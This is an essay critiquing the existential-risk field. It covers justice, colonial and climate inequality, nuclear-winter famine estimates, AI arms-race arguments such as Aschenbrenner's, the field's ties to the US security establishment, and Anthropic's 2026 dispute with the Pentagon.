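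The argument from the definition confuses what killers intend with what they achieve. Bostrom's typology includes permanent worldwide tyranny, so a Nazi empire that conquered the planet and lasted forever would have counted. It leaves out the permanent destruction of one people while others survive. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether one people can make up for the loss of another. A larger population elsewhere can replace what was lost if the value of the future is the sum of everyone's well-being, but nothing can replace it if a language or way of life has value of its own. Schuster and Woods quote the Ojibwe activist Winona LaDuke, who says that over 2,000 Indigenous nations have disappeared from the western hemisphere. On the second view, each disappearance was an irreversible loss.

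They also quote the Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte, who disputes that the apocalypse lies in the future. He says Indigenous peoples have already endured, under colonialism, the hardships that many others dread from the climate crisis, including collapsing ecosystems, economic ruin and forced relocation. Many Indigenous people see themselves as living after an apocalypse.

The history supports him. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about 56 million Indigenous people had died in the Americas by 1600, roughly 90% of the population there and a tenth of the world's. Disease killed most of them, and war, enslavement and displacement made the epidemics deadlier. Some researchers in the field define a global catastrophe as the death of about a tenth of humanity, so by their standard a global catastrophe began in 1492. Anyone who wants to know how people recover from such losses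 has good reason to study the Indigenous peoples who did.

### When a scale becomes a ranking

Defenders of Bostrom can reply that sorting disasters by size is different from ranking them by moral importance. A seismologist who records an earthquake as magnitude 6 does not mean that its victims matter less than those of a magnitude 8. This reply is a fair defence of Bostrom's grid, but it works less well for how some of the field's philosophers set priorities.

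Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), became one of longtermism's founding texts. He argued that what matters most "from a global perspective" is the path our descendants take over millions, billions and trillions of years. He used expected-value reasoning, as longtermists generally do.

This reasoning can lead to uncomfortable conclusions. The 1994 genocide in Rwanda killed about 800,000 people. If only the number of lives counts, then on the estimate of 10^16 future people that Cremer and Kemp cite, preventing the genocide would have been worth less than reducing the chance of extinction by one in ten billion.

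Beckstead restricted his claim to good and bad consequences for the world in general, leaving aside other moral considerations. Someone can therefore accept his thesis and still believe that governments had a duty to stop the killing in Rwanda, however the consequences add up. Genocide can also destabilise a region for decades, so even a strict longtermist has some reason to prevent it. But Bostrom's Maxipok rule, which puts avoiding existential disaster first, does turn his classification into a ranking.

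Many people in the field argue, more modestly, that extinction deserves more attention because so few people study it. Bostrom complained in 2013 that a database of academic papers held 900 on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. Schuster and Woods repeated the search in March 2020 and found 2,103 papers on dung beetles, 100 on human extinction and 7,166 on genocide. They take these counts as evidence that the field ignores a huge body of relevant research.

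Judging by the same figures, one more researcher would probably add more to the study of extinction than to that of genocide. Both points seem right. People who worry that somebody might release an engineered plague could learn from historians of genocide, who know a good deal about how ordinary officials come to take part in mass killing.

### The value of a life in a rich country

In one paragraph of his thesis, Beckstead suggested that saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. He reasoned that richer countries innovate more and their workers produce more, so saving a life there has larger "ripple effects" on the future. The paragraph has caused a long and bitter dispute. Émile Torres has cited it as evidence that longtermism supports white supremacy, in the academic sense of a system that preserves white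 people's advantages.

Beckstead's defenders reply that the argument has nothing to do with race, because in the twelfth century the same reasoning would have favoured people in what is now Turkey over people in Britain, which was far behind in science. The paragraph fills less than a page of a nearly 200-page thesis, and other longtermists do not seem to have built on it. Beckstead also explicitly set questions of justice aside.

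Beckstead's own record also counts against the accusation. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, notes that Beckstead had been director of research at Giving What We Can and a summer analyst at GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. As a student, he had pledged to give half of his after-tax income until retirement to fighting poverty in the developing world.

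The phrase "other things being equal" also matters, because in practice costs are far from equal. If saving a life costs $5,000 in a poor country and $1 million in a rich one, which is roughly realistic, a donor should choose the rich country only if saving a life there is at least 200 times as important. That is hard to believe, and if inequality makes the world less stable, the ripple effects might even favour saving the life in the poor country. Some otherwise sympathetic readers wished Beckstead had mentioned the difference in cost.

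Torres also argued that longtermists must favour giving money to the rich over giving it to the very poor. Belfield (2021), in *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, denies this. He says longtermists may pay scientists or charities in rich countries, but they do so for the sake of future generations, who have no vote and cannot affect us. He finds the accusation of white supremacy ironic, because the movement argues on behalf of the voiceless.

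This is a good answer to the charge about motives, but the method still has a problem. Wilkinson's *How to neglect the long term* states the principle, accepted by most longtermists, that a person's race, sex or nationality makes no difference to how much their life counts. Beckstead's paragraph is compatible with that principle, because he counts everybody's well-being equally and then lets people's usefulness to others decide whom it is best to save. Health services reason similarly when they vaccinate nurses first.

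But a country's productivity depends partly on who colonised whom. Under this reasoning, the results of an old injustice could therefore become a reason to neglect its victims. Longtermists who find that unacceptable need a principle of justice as well as the principle that everyone counts equally.

### One species, many interests

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to treating humanity as a single subject. Writers in the field use the word both for a population in danger and for an agent that has put itself in danger through "our" technology. Hobson and Corry say this hides large inequalities in who faces the risk and who produces it.

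They add that people who claimed to act for humanity or civilisation have often excluded others from it, as when colonisers classed whole peoples as savages who belonged to nature. They fear that a programme to secure humanity, especially one modelled on national security, could serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

The idea that all people share an interest is easiest to defend when the threat is extinction, because it would kill rich and poor alike and almost nobody wants it. But measures to prevent it would affect people differently. If governments sprayed particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, they would have to choose one level of cooling for everyone, and Russia and Bangladesh would probably want different levels. A long pause in AI development might do very little harm to a healthy person in Oxford, but much more to someone with a disease that AI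 could help cure.

A single probability of extinction does not show these differences. If one policy halved the risk by making poor countries poorer and another halved it by taxing rich ones, the two would look identical in a table of extinction risks. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) expresses existential risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure. It applies the formula to humanity as a whole, but researchers could help show the differences by estimating vulnerability and exposure separately for each country or social class.

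### Moving danger elsewhere

Exposure to risk is often unequal because companies and governments move the danger elsewhere. The literary scholar Molly Wallace, whom Schuster and Woods quote, calls this the "outsourcing of risk". Companies and governments use differences in regulation and power to put dangerous factories, mines, weapons tests and waste where people are least able to object, while keeping the profits and decisions at home.

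Nuclear testing is the clearest example among the subjects the field studies. Between 1946 and 1958 the United States exploded 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, which it governed for most of that time on behalf of the United Nations. Their combined power was about 100 times that of all the atmospheric tests in Nevada. In March 1954 a hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the expected force, and fallout drifted onto the inhabited atoll of Rongelap. The Americans did not evacuate it until two days later. A tribunal later awarded Marshallese claimants more than $2 billion, but the United States had provided only $150 million for the fund meant to pay them.

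The oil trader Trafigura did something similar with toxic waste in 2006. It had a ship in Amsterdam carrying the waste, and rejected a quote of about €1,000 per cubic metre to treat it. It then paid a contractor in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire, about $35 per cubic metre, and the contractor dumped more than 500 cubic metres around the city. Over 100,000 people sought medical help, and the authorities attributed 15 deaths to the waste. Trafigura denied that the waste could have killed anyone. It paid the Ivorian government about $200 million and later settled with about 30,000 residents for £30 million, without admitting liability.

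Neither case came close to threatening humanity, so someone who studies only extinction could fairly consider both outside their subject. Nobody can outsource the risk of extinction, since extinction would also kill whoever made the decision. But outsourcing smaller risks can make larger disasters more likely, because people who don't suffer from small accidents have less reason to prevent big ones.

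The history of nuclear testing gives this idea some support. In 1954, the Marshallese petitioned the United Nations to stop American nuclear tests in their islands, but the United States went on testing there for another four years. In the late 1950s, scientists in St Louis began measuring radioactive strontium from fallout in American children's baby teeth. Public alarm about fallout at home helped bring about the 1963 treaty banning tests in the atmosphere.

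### Climate change and global justice

The field's researchers have long concentrated on what Jones (2023), in *Beyond 'Error and Terror'*, calls "error and terror", the accidents and attacks by which a few people with powerful technology might cause a catastrophe. She thinks this work is valuable but incomplete. Her chapter appears in *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an introduction to the field written mostly by researchers linked to the Cambridge centre. In the preface, Martin Rees, the astronomer who co-founded the centre, says that poorer countries, and the poorest people in them, will suffer most from warming.

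Jones uses climate change to show what researchers miss when they leave out justice. The United States produced about 25% of all carbon dioxide emissions between 1751 and 2017, and the European Union and Britain another 22%. China produced 12.7%, while India, Africa and South America produced about 3% each. Between 1990 and 2015, the richest tenth of the world's people caused 52% of emissions and the poorest half caused 7%. The countries most vulnerable to the damage are mostly poor ones that have emitted very little.

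She argues that economic rules make this worse. Foreign investors can sue governments over environmental laws that reduce their profits. Patents make it harder for poor countries to import solar technology. By 2018, developing countries were spending on average more than 10% of their revenue on debt repayments, leaving less for flood defences. Countries south of the Sahara received over $160 billion in loans, aid and investment in 2015, but lost at least $203 billion through tax avoidance, debt repayments, the profits of foreign companies and illegal trade.

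Climate policy can also shift harm from some people to others. Governments have displaced poor communities to build hydroelectric dams, and turning crops into fuel has raised food prices. Jones contrasts all this with Toby Ord's description of climate change as "the aggregation of small effects from the choices of everyone in the world". On her figures, that description is a poor account of who caused climate change. It fits the future slightly better, because stopping warming now requires large emissions cuts in China and India. Jones also acknowledges that the richest tenth includes people on every continent.

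Her main practical claim is that ignoring justice makes agreements harder to reach. She says rich countries spent decades playing down their responsibility, which destroyed trust and delayed action by everyone. That seems right, but concessions to poor countries also caused delay. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that imposed limits on rich countries alone. The Kyoto Protocol imposed such limits, and the United States never ratified it. A fair agreement that the most powerful countries refuse to join may not reduce the risk much.

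Jones calls for similar research on AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons. Pandemics already offer an example. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of a deadly bird flu virus to the World Health Organization because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Scientists needed the samples to detect a dangerous mutation early, so an unfair arrangement had made the whole world less safe. When the organisation's members adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025, they left the dispute over exchanging samples for vaccines to a later annex.

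### AI and the Global South

Singh and Vale go further than Jones in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, an essay published by the AI Now Institute in New York. They argue that present and near-future AI threatens people in poorer countries with harms "of equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to those researchers fear from superintelligence, and they give military, economic and environmental examples.

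The military examples include partly autonomous weapons that rich countries develop and use in the Middle East and Africa. According to a UN panel, one side in Libya's civil war attacked retreating troops with weapons that could find their own targets. The economic danger is that companies will replace workers with bots in places such as Philippine call centres. Singh and Vale cite a 2021 press report that call centres used bots less than 10% of the time before the pandemic and might use them 35% of the time by the end of that year. The environmental harms come from mining and from electronic waste, much of which ends up in poorer countries.

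These are serious harms, but the essay doesn't give enough evidence that they equal extinction. Losing a call-centre job can ruin a family, but it does not usually kill its members or stop them from recovering. The forecast about jobs was also premature. The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.8 million people in 2024, several hundred thousand more than in 2021, though AI systems have improved a great deal since then.

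Singh and Vale's better argument draws on Bostrom's own typology. One of his classes of existential risk is that humanity reaches technological maturity in a form that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". They say a world should count as flawed in this sense if it avoided a hostile superintelligence, or even built a benevolent one, but caused ecological collapse and widespread misery among vulnerable people in doing so.

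They would be right under Bostrom's definition if the misery were permanent, but a temporary increase in inequality would not count as an existential catastrophe, however bad it was. If AI made most workers unnecessary, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, a few rich countries or companies might keep everyone else poor indefinitely. Longtermists already worry that bad values could become permanent, so they have their own reasons to study this possibility.

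### Famine after a distant war

A nuclear war could starve many people in countries that had no part in it. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where rain could not wash it out. It would dim the sun for years and cool the land, and harvests would shrink. Lili Xia and colleagues combined models of the climate, crops and fisheries to estimate the results in *Nature Food* in 2022. These are three of their six scenarios:

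| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed in the attacks | Without food two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 weapons of about Hiroshima size | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia, 4,400 larger weapons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The famine would kill about nine times as many people as the attacks in the smallest war, and about 15 times as many in the other two. India and Pakistan together have about 1.7 billion people. Even if everyone in both countries died in the second war in the table, more than 900 million of the dead would be from other countries.

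Jonas Jägermeyr and colleagues studied the smallest of these wars in 2020 and found that the cold would reduce harvests most in northern regions, including the United States, Europe and China. Stored grain and trade would make up for most of the loss in the first year. After that, exporting countries would have less to sell, and the shortage would spread to poorer countries that depend on imports. By the fifth year, supplies of maize and wheat would have fallen by more than 20% in 71 countries with 1.3 billion people. In Liu and colleagues' terms, the northern farms are highly exposed to the cold, but people who cannot outbid others for grain are more vulnerable to hunger.

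After an all-out war, though, wealth would help much less than having farmland in the right place. Most people in the rich northern countries would starve too, while Australia would be among the best places to be.

These estimates are uncertain. The table assumes that all international trade stops and that farmers do not switch to hardier crops. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the smallest war and found that far less soot would reach the upper atmosphere, so the cooling would be slight. By contrast, Yuning Shi and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University estimated in 2025 that world maize production would fall by 7% after the smallest war and 80% after the largest, and by up to 87% if damage to the ozone layer let in more ultraviolet light.

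A researcher who cared only about extinction might take little interest in the two smaller wars, but someone who asked who would starve would want importing countries to hold larger grain reserves and exporters to promise to keep selling. Some people in the field do work on this. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, co-founded by the engineer David Denkenberger, studies how to feed everyone without normal sunlight.

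### Who takes part

Effective altruists often answer these complaints by pointing to their work on poverty. GiveWell, which has close ties to the movement, directed about $400 million to global health and poverty programmes in 2024, about as much as the existential risk field's largest funder gave for AI safety in 2025. Belfield adds that most longtermists first wanted to end extreme poverty or factory farming, and feel torn about working on anything else. This is good evidence that the movement cares about poor people, but it does not answer the complaint about the existential risk field, because aid such as mosquito nets does not give people a say in how others protect them from extinction.

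In the comments on Belfield's post, a co-director of the Cambridge centre accepted part of the criticism but strongly objected to how Torres made it. He wrote that the field should grow beyond the elite British and American circles where it began. He thought that otherwise it would probably miss important considerations, and other people would have less reason to accept its proposals.

The field has become somewhat more international since then. Clarissa Rios Rojas, a Peruvian scientist, co-edited *The Era of Global Risk*. The ILINA Program in Nairobi trains African researchers in AI safety and governance, and Concordia AI works on AI safety in Beijing. In 2023 the Spanish-speaking group Riesgos Catastróficos Globales published a plan, written with Denkenberger and others, for feeding Argentina after a sudden loss of sunlight. The plan shows how wider participation can change the questions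 people ask, since Argentina might then be one of the few countries with food to export.

These groups are small, and most of the money still comes from the rich countries where the field began. Taking part in research also doesn't necessarily give people a say in decisions. Most of the 122 countries that voted in 2017 for a treaty to ban nuclear weapons were in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. None of the nine nuclear-armed countries has joined the treaty.

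## How close is the field to the military?

The United States and Britain, the two governments that existential risk researchers advise most, are among the nuclear-armed countries that rejected the ban. Some critics think the field has grown too comfortable with those countries' armed forces. They complain that it studies weapons but neglects armies and arms makers as causes of danger, that it shares money and staff with the national security world, and that its advice encourages arms races. Each complaint needs its own evidence, since a researcher could take Pentagon funding and still write well about why wars start.

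### Weapons and the people who order them

The field's best-known writers discuss weapons at length. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord describes nuclear winter, the narrow escapes of the Cold War and the secret biological weapons programmes of several states. He complains that the body overseeing the ban on biological weapons has a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant.

Ord gives less space to war itself, although he thinks it matters enormously. He calls war between great powers a "risk factor", meaning that it makes existential catastrophes more likely but isn't one itself. He guesses that about a tenth of the coming century's existential risk would disappear if people knew there would be no such war. Since he puts the total risk at one in six, great-power war would account for about 1.7 percentage points of it. He puts the risk from nuclear war alone at 0.1 percent.

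MacAskill also has a section on great-power war in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), but neither he nor Ord gives comparable attention to military budgets or the arms trade. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2024, and the hundred largest arms companies sold $679 billion worth of arms and military services. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers how a government might take over an AI project, but he is more interested in who wins the AI race and how careful they are than in why states are racing.

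If Ord's estimate is anywhere near right, the field should be spending a lot on preventing war. Open Philanthropy gave roughly $6 million for research on nuclear winter, which helped to pay for the famine estimates by Xia and her colleagues. That is about 3% of what it had granted for risks from AI by the end of 2021. The usual reason given for not spending more is that universities and governments already study war. This reason has become weaker because the MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest private funders of work on nuclear weapons, announced in 2021 that it would stop funding that work.

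### When armies use AI

*The Era of Global Risk*, edited by Beard and colleagues, contains good evidence on the other side. In a chapter on military AI, Matthijs Maas, Kayla Lucero-Matteucci and Di Cooke partly agree with the critics. They write that researchers, with few exceptions, have paid little attention to how military uses of AI could cause a catastrophe, and have mostly searched military history for lessons about civilian AI.

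They count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least a million people, across several regions, within a few years. They doubt that autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human operator, could cause one soon. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has calculated that small armed drones costing $100 each could kill 100,000 people for about $40 million, if half the drones failed and delivery doubled the price. On his figures, killing a million people would take two million drones and $400 million.

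Maas and his co-authors thought it would be hard to get so many drones. They cited a 2019 forecast that buyers around the world would acquire about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. The war in Ukraine has made that forecast outdated. Ukraine says it alone produced more than two million drones in 2024. Most of them fly short distances under a human pilot's control, so they are not the swarms Aguirre fears, but a shortage of drones no longer offers much protection.

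Maas and his co-authors worry more about AI in the neighbourhood of nuclear weapons, and describe six ways it could help to start a nuclear war:

- An army could let AI authorise a launch or choose the targets. Few governments seem to want this.
- Faster fighting could leave commanders too little time to check a warning. A country might also act rashly because it overestimates its enemy's AI.
- AI could fail in a system that nuclear forces depend on indirectly, such as an electricity grid.
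- Convincing false reports could mislead leaders during a crisis, and a third country might spread them on purpose.
- AI could help attackers break into the computers that control nuclear weapons. Even an attack on conventional forces might look like preparation for a nuclear strike.
- Cheap drones that track submarines could make a surprise attack look winnable, and so frighten the country that relies on those submarines to retaliate.

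Two nervous governments and a system that works slightly worse than its buyers believe would be enough to cause any of these, even if the system had no goals of its own. The chapter also covers governments' plans for using their weapons, including the American war plan of 1962, which would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the Soviet bloc and China. After Carl Sagan and his colleagues publicised nuclear winter in 1983, the Reagan administration said it had very little confidence in such predictions. One Defense Department employee wrote that the government ought to be "a bit chagrined" at having missed the effect of smoke.

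The field can fairly be accused of neglecting armed forces as institutions with budgets and interests of their own, but not of ignoring war. Maas and his co-authors support arms control and want defence scholars to work with the arms industry on red lines and clearer purchasing rules. But they say little about what arms makers gain from rivalry, or why a government might prefer not to know how dangerous its weapons are.

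### Who pays whom?

Critics sometimes conflate military funding of the field with the field's funding of security research. There is much more evidence of the second. Cremer and Kemp's 2021 list of the field's main funders includes no defence ministry or arms company, although they warned that it was incomplete.

The clearest case is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended a founding grant of $55 million, which was large by the foundation's standards at the time. Two more grants followed in 2021, totaling about $47 million. CSET says these brought its funding for 2019 to 2025 above $100 million, and that by then it had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced over 120 reports.

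Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, which explains the foundation's first grant, describes a founding team drawn largely from government. Jason Matheny, the director, had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. William Hannas had been a senior analyst of Chinese science at the CIA, and Michael Sulmeyer had worked on cyber policy and arms control at the Pentagon. Helen Toner came from Open Philanthropy.

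Matheny had been involved in both existential risk research and national security for years. According to The Cipher Brief's *Jason Matheny*, he worked at Oxford before he joined IARPA. He also wrote an early paper on reducing the risk of human extinction, and Cremer and Kemp took their low estimate of the number of future people from him. He joined the Biden White House in 2021 and became president of RAND in 2022. RAND is a research organisation that began as a project for the US Army Air Forces and still gets much of its money from the American government. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023. It also supported the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which has placed technology fellows in Congress and in government departments, including the Pentagon.

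Some money has flowed the other way, from security agencies to research that the field uses. From 2011 IARPA paid for forecasting tournaments, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues found that some amateurs could predict world events remarkably well. Matheny helped to start that programme, and existential risk researchers now use its methods to estimate the chance of disaster. American computer scientists have also long taken defence research grants, so a full audit of university AI safety work would probably find more security funding. None of this suggests that the field has depended on military money to survive.

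Open Philanthropy said it wanted to change how officials think. It believed that people in national security cared too much about "technological superiority", which does nothing to prevent accidents and could worsen arms races or tempt a country to strike first. Better advice might make officials more careful. The foundation also worried that CSET might prompt regulation of AI too early, that its advice might be premature, that Matheny might leave, and that CSET might run into trouble, as new organisations often do. It did not mention that a Washington think tank full of former intelligence officers might strengthen the case for superiority.

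That seems a strange omission. One of CSET's stated goals was to study technology in countries "of interest to U.S. policy communities", which in practice meant mainly China. The foundation's money got the field a hearing in Washington, but in return the field had to work on questions policymakers there were already asking. The ties are real and well documented, but they are evidence of a shared outlook more than of military control.

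### How defensive measures start a race

Two countries can end up in an arms race even if neither wants a war. Suppose one builds missiles because it fears an attack. Its neighbour cannot be sure that the missiles are for defence, so it builds some too, which the first country takes as proof that its fear was justified. Both have then spent heavily to become less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

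Mistakes about a rival's strength make an arms race even worse. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961 American intelligence had concluded that the Soviets had at most a couple of dozen, and they actually had only a handful. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviets spent the following years catching up.

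AI does badly on both of Jervis's tests. A model that finds software flaws can help a country repair its own systems or break into another's, and outsiders cannot easily tell which its owner intends. If people also believe that the first country to build superintelligence will win everything, waiting will seem reckless to them.

CSET's work on computer chips shows how hard it is to judge advice in this situation. In 2020 two of its researchers, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, published *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, which recommended restricting exports of chipmaking equipment. Flynn had previously worked on AI governance at the Future of Humanity Institute. In October 2022 the American government imposed sweeping export controls on chipmaking equipment and advanced AI chips.

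People who want to slow AI down often favor these controls, because a country with fewer chips cannot race as fast and its rival can be more careful. But Chinese leaders also saw from the controls that the United States meant to hold their country back, which gave them a strong reason to build a chip industry that nobody else could control. It is too early to say which effect will matter more, but money meant to reduce worldwide risk helped one great power compete with another.

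### "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, co-author of the growth models, went much further in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay he published in June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him. It was widely read in Washington and Silicon Valley. He argued that AI would probably be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Millions of copies could then automate the research, make ten years of progress in one year or less, and produce a superintelligence. He thought the superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, possibly even over countries with nuclear weapons.

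Aschenbrenner did not believe a start-up could handle superintelligence. He warned that security at the AI laboratories was so poor that China could steal their most important secrets. He expected the American government to take charge of building superintelligence by about 2027 or 2028, much as it had with the atomic bomb, and he wanted the United States and its allies to win the race.

His argument about safety depends on the size of the United States' lead. With a two-year lead, the country could take a year to make the system safe and still finish first, but with a two-month lead it would have to rush. Once it was clearly winning, it could offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits.

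But the American project could itself shrink the lead. Suppose the United States starts with a two-year lead, and China responds to the project by doubling its spending and stealing a model, cutting the lead to three months. The project would then have used up the year meant for safety. Aschenbrenner could reply that China would compete hard whatever the Americans did. If that is true, the project shrinks the lead by less than it seems to. But if Chinese leaders are still undecided, an American crash programme might persuade them to compete hard.

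Some of the sharpest replies came from inside the field. Gideon Futerman argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the essay turned AI into a question of national survival, which made cooperation look naive. He and Corin Katzke developed the point in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), arguing that the beliefs that make people want to race are also reasons to expect the race to end badly. If superintelligence would give one country power over all the others, those others would have good reason to attack before it was ready. And if the technology is that powerful, a rushed project might lose control of it.

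Dan Hendrycks, a leading AI safety researcher, reached a similar verdict in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). He wrote it with two people who were not pacifists: Eric Schmidt, one of the field's donors, and Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI did work for the Pentagon. They argued that rivals would sabotage any bid for dominance, first by hacking and if necessary by bombing data centres, and they hoped that fear of sabotage would deter everyone from trying. This strategy still relies on threats, and a country might mistake a civilian data centre for part of such a bid.

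Official thinking moved closer to Aschenbrenner's view. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for AI with human-level abilities, and in July 2025 the Trump administration titled its AI plan *Winning the Race*. However, hawks in Washington needed little persuading from him to compete with China, and the government has not taken over the AI laboratories. Aschenbrenner also founded an investment fund that bets on AI, which gives him a financial stake in its growth.

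So the charge that the field encourages arms races is true of one influential part of it but not of another. Bostrom and his colleagues warned about such races in 2013, eleven years before the essay appeared.

### What AI companies will do for the Pentagon

AI companies are separate from the existential risk field, but they employ many people from it, and several of its donors were early investors in Anthropic. The companies have also moved closer to the armed forces. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. That July, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

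By then Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the court's opinion, the company still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and the company refused on 26 February.

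President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hegseth wrote that "America's warfighters will never be held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

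Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the courts ruled differently. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic, which made little sense if it truly feared sabotage.

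In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought the government did not have to show malice. It was enough that Claude had refused some questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malice. As of 20 November the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case, but Morse thought it probably would in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026).

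The two sides describe the restrictions differently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on television that the company's terms also rule out weapons development and software for managing a battlefield. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost, includes his remarks and cites a CNBC report that American forces used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian account of the dispute, cites an Al Jazeera report that American forces had already used Claude in the January operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader.

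A company that simply served the Pentagon would have signed, though anti-militarists can reasonably point out that Anthropic objected to two uses and accepted many others. The affair also showed that warnings about AI can be used against the people who give them. In *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026), Foretek reports that a think tank aligned with Trump cited Anthropic's statements about the dangers of advanced AI as a reason to side with the government.

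### Scientists against weapons

Defenders of the field can claim a long anti-war tradition. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the atomic bomb project in 1944 when he learned that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. He signed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto and helped found the Pugwash conferences in 1957, where Soviet and Western scientists could talk privately about disarmament. Those conversations helped lay the groundwork for the 1963 test ban and the treaty against biological weapons. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* still campaigns against nuclear arms.

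The Future of Life Institute has continued this tradition. In 2015 it published an open letter from AI researchers against autonomous weapons, and in 2017 it released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones kill students and politicians. Stuart Russell, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI, called for a ban at the end of the film, which got a sequel in 2021. It would be hard to call this campaign militaristic. United Nations talks on such weapons began in 2014 and produced no treaty in their first ten years.

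Earlier campaigns have done better. Maas and his co-authors point out that states and activists have slowed or limited several kinds of weapon, including blinding lasers and radiological weapons. Most of these had doubtful military value. AI is useful for almost everything an army does, from repairing lorries to choosing targets, so a general ban on military AI would be far harder to win.

### Does restraint require access?

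Many people in the field believe they have to work with governments and armed forces. Only governments can sign treaties, and only people with clearance can inspect a secret system or make it safer. For example, the coded locks that stop a thief or a rogue officer from setting off a nuclear bomb were developed by engineers at American weapons laboratories, work that protesters could not have done. Supporters of this view also argue that if responsible people refuse to help, armies will take advice from less responsible ones.

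The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. In July 1945, Leo Szilard and about 70 other scientists on the bomb project signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the weapon on Japan without first offering surrender terms. They had as much access as scientists could hope for, but the petition did not reach him before the bombing. In 1949 a committee under Robert Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered work to go ahead, and in 1954 the government revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance, partly because of his opposition.

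Anthropic's experience in 2026 was partly similar. The company had access to classified work and used it to insist on limits, and the government tried to replace Anthropic. Access seems to give advisers more influence when they recommend making weapons more reliable or secure, which commanders already want, than when they recommend stopping.

Anarchists doubt that armed forces can be part of the solution. In *Armed 'Green' Disaster Capitalism*, Dunlap and Edwards (2026) examine NATO and European armies that present themselves as helping to fight climate change. These armies warn that a hotter world will bring more wars, then use the warning to justify more money and equipment. Dunlap and Edwards consider the warning self-fulfilling, because making and running the equipment uses more energy and minerals and further damages the environment, which the armies then use to justify further warnings.

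Dunlap and Edwards write about the climate, but their argument extends easily to existential risk researchers. If a researcher tells generals that AI could destabilise the world, the generals may reply that they therefore need more AI. Advisers can also make a dangerous programme look responsible. Dunlap and Edwards want governments to publish what their armed forces consume, cut military spending, convert arms factories to civilian work and eventually abolish armies. Until then, they look to communities that organise their own energy supplies and disaster relief.

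They also dispute the evidence that environmental scarcity causes wars, and argue that politics and economic power matter much more. If they are right, some warnings from the left are weaker too, including Kemp's story about 2075.

An obvious difficulty with their proposal is what a country should do if its neighbour keeps its army. Community energy projects would not have stopped Russia's advance on Kyiv in 2022. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, one of the agreements Dunlap and Edwards want governments to build on, illustrates the problem. Campaigners outside government did much to bring it about, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, began to leave it.

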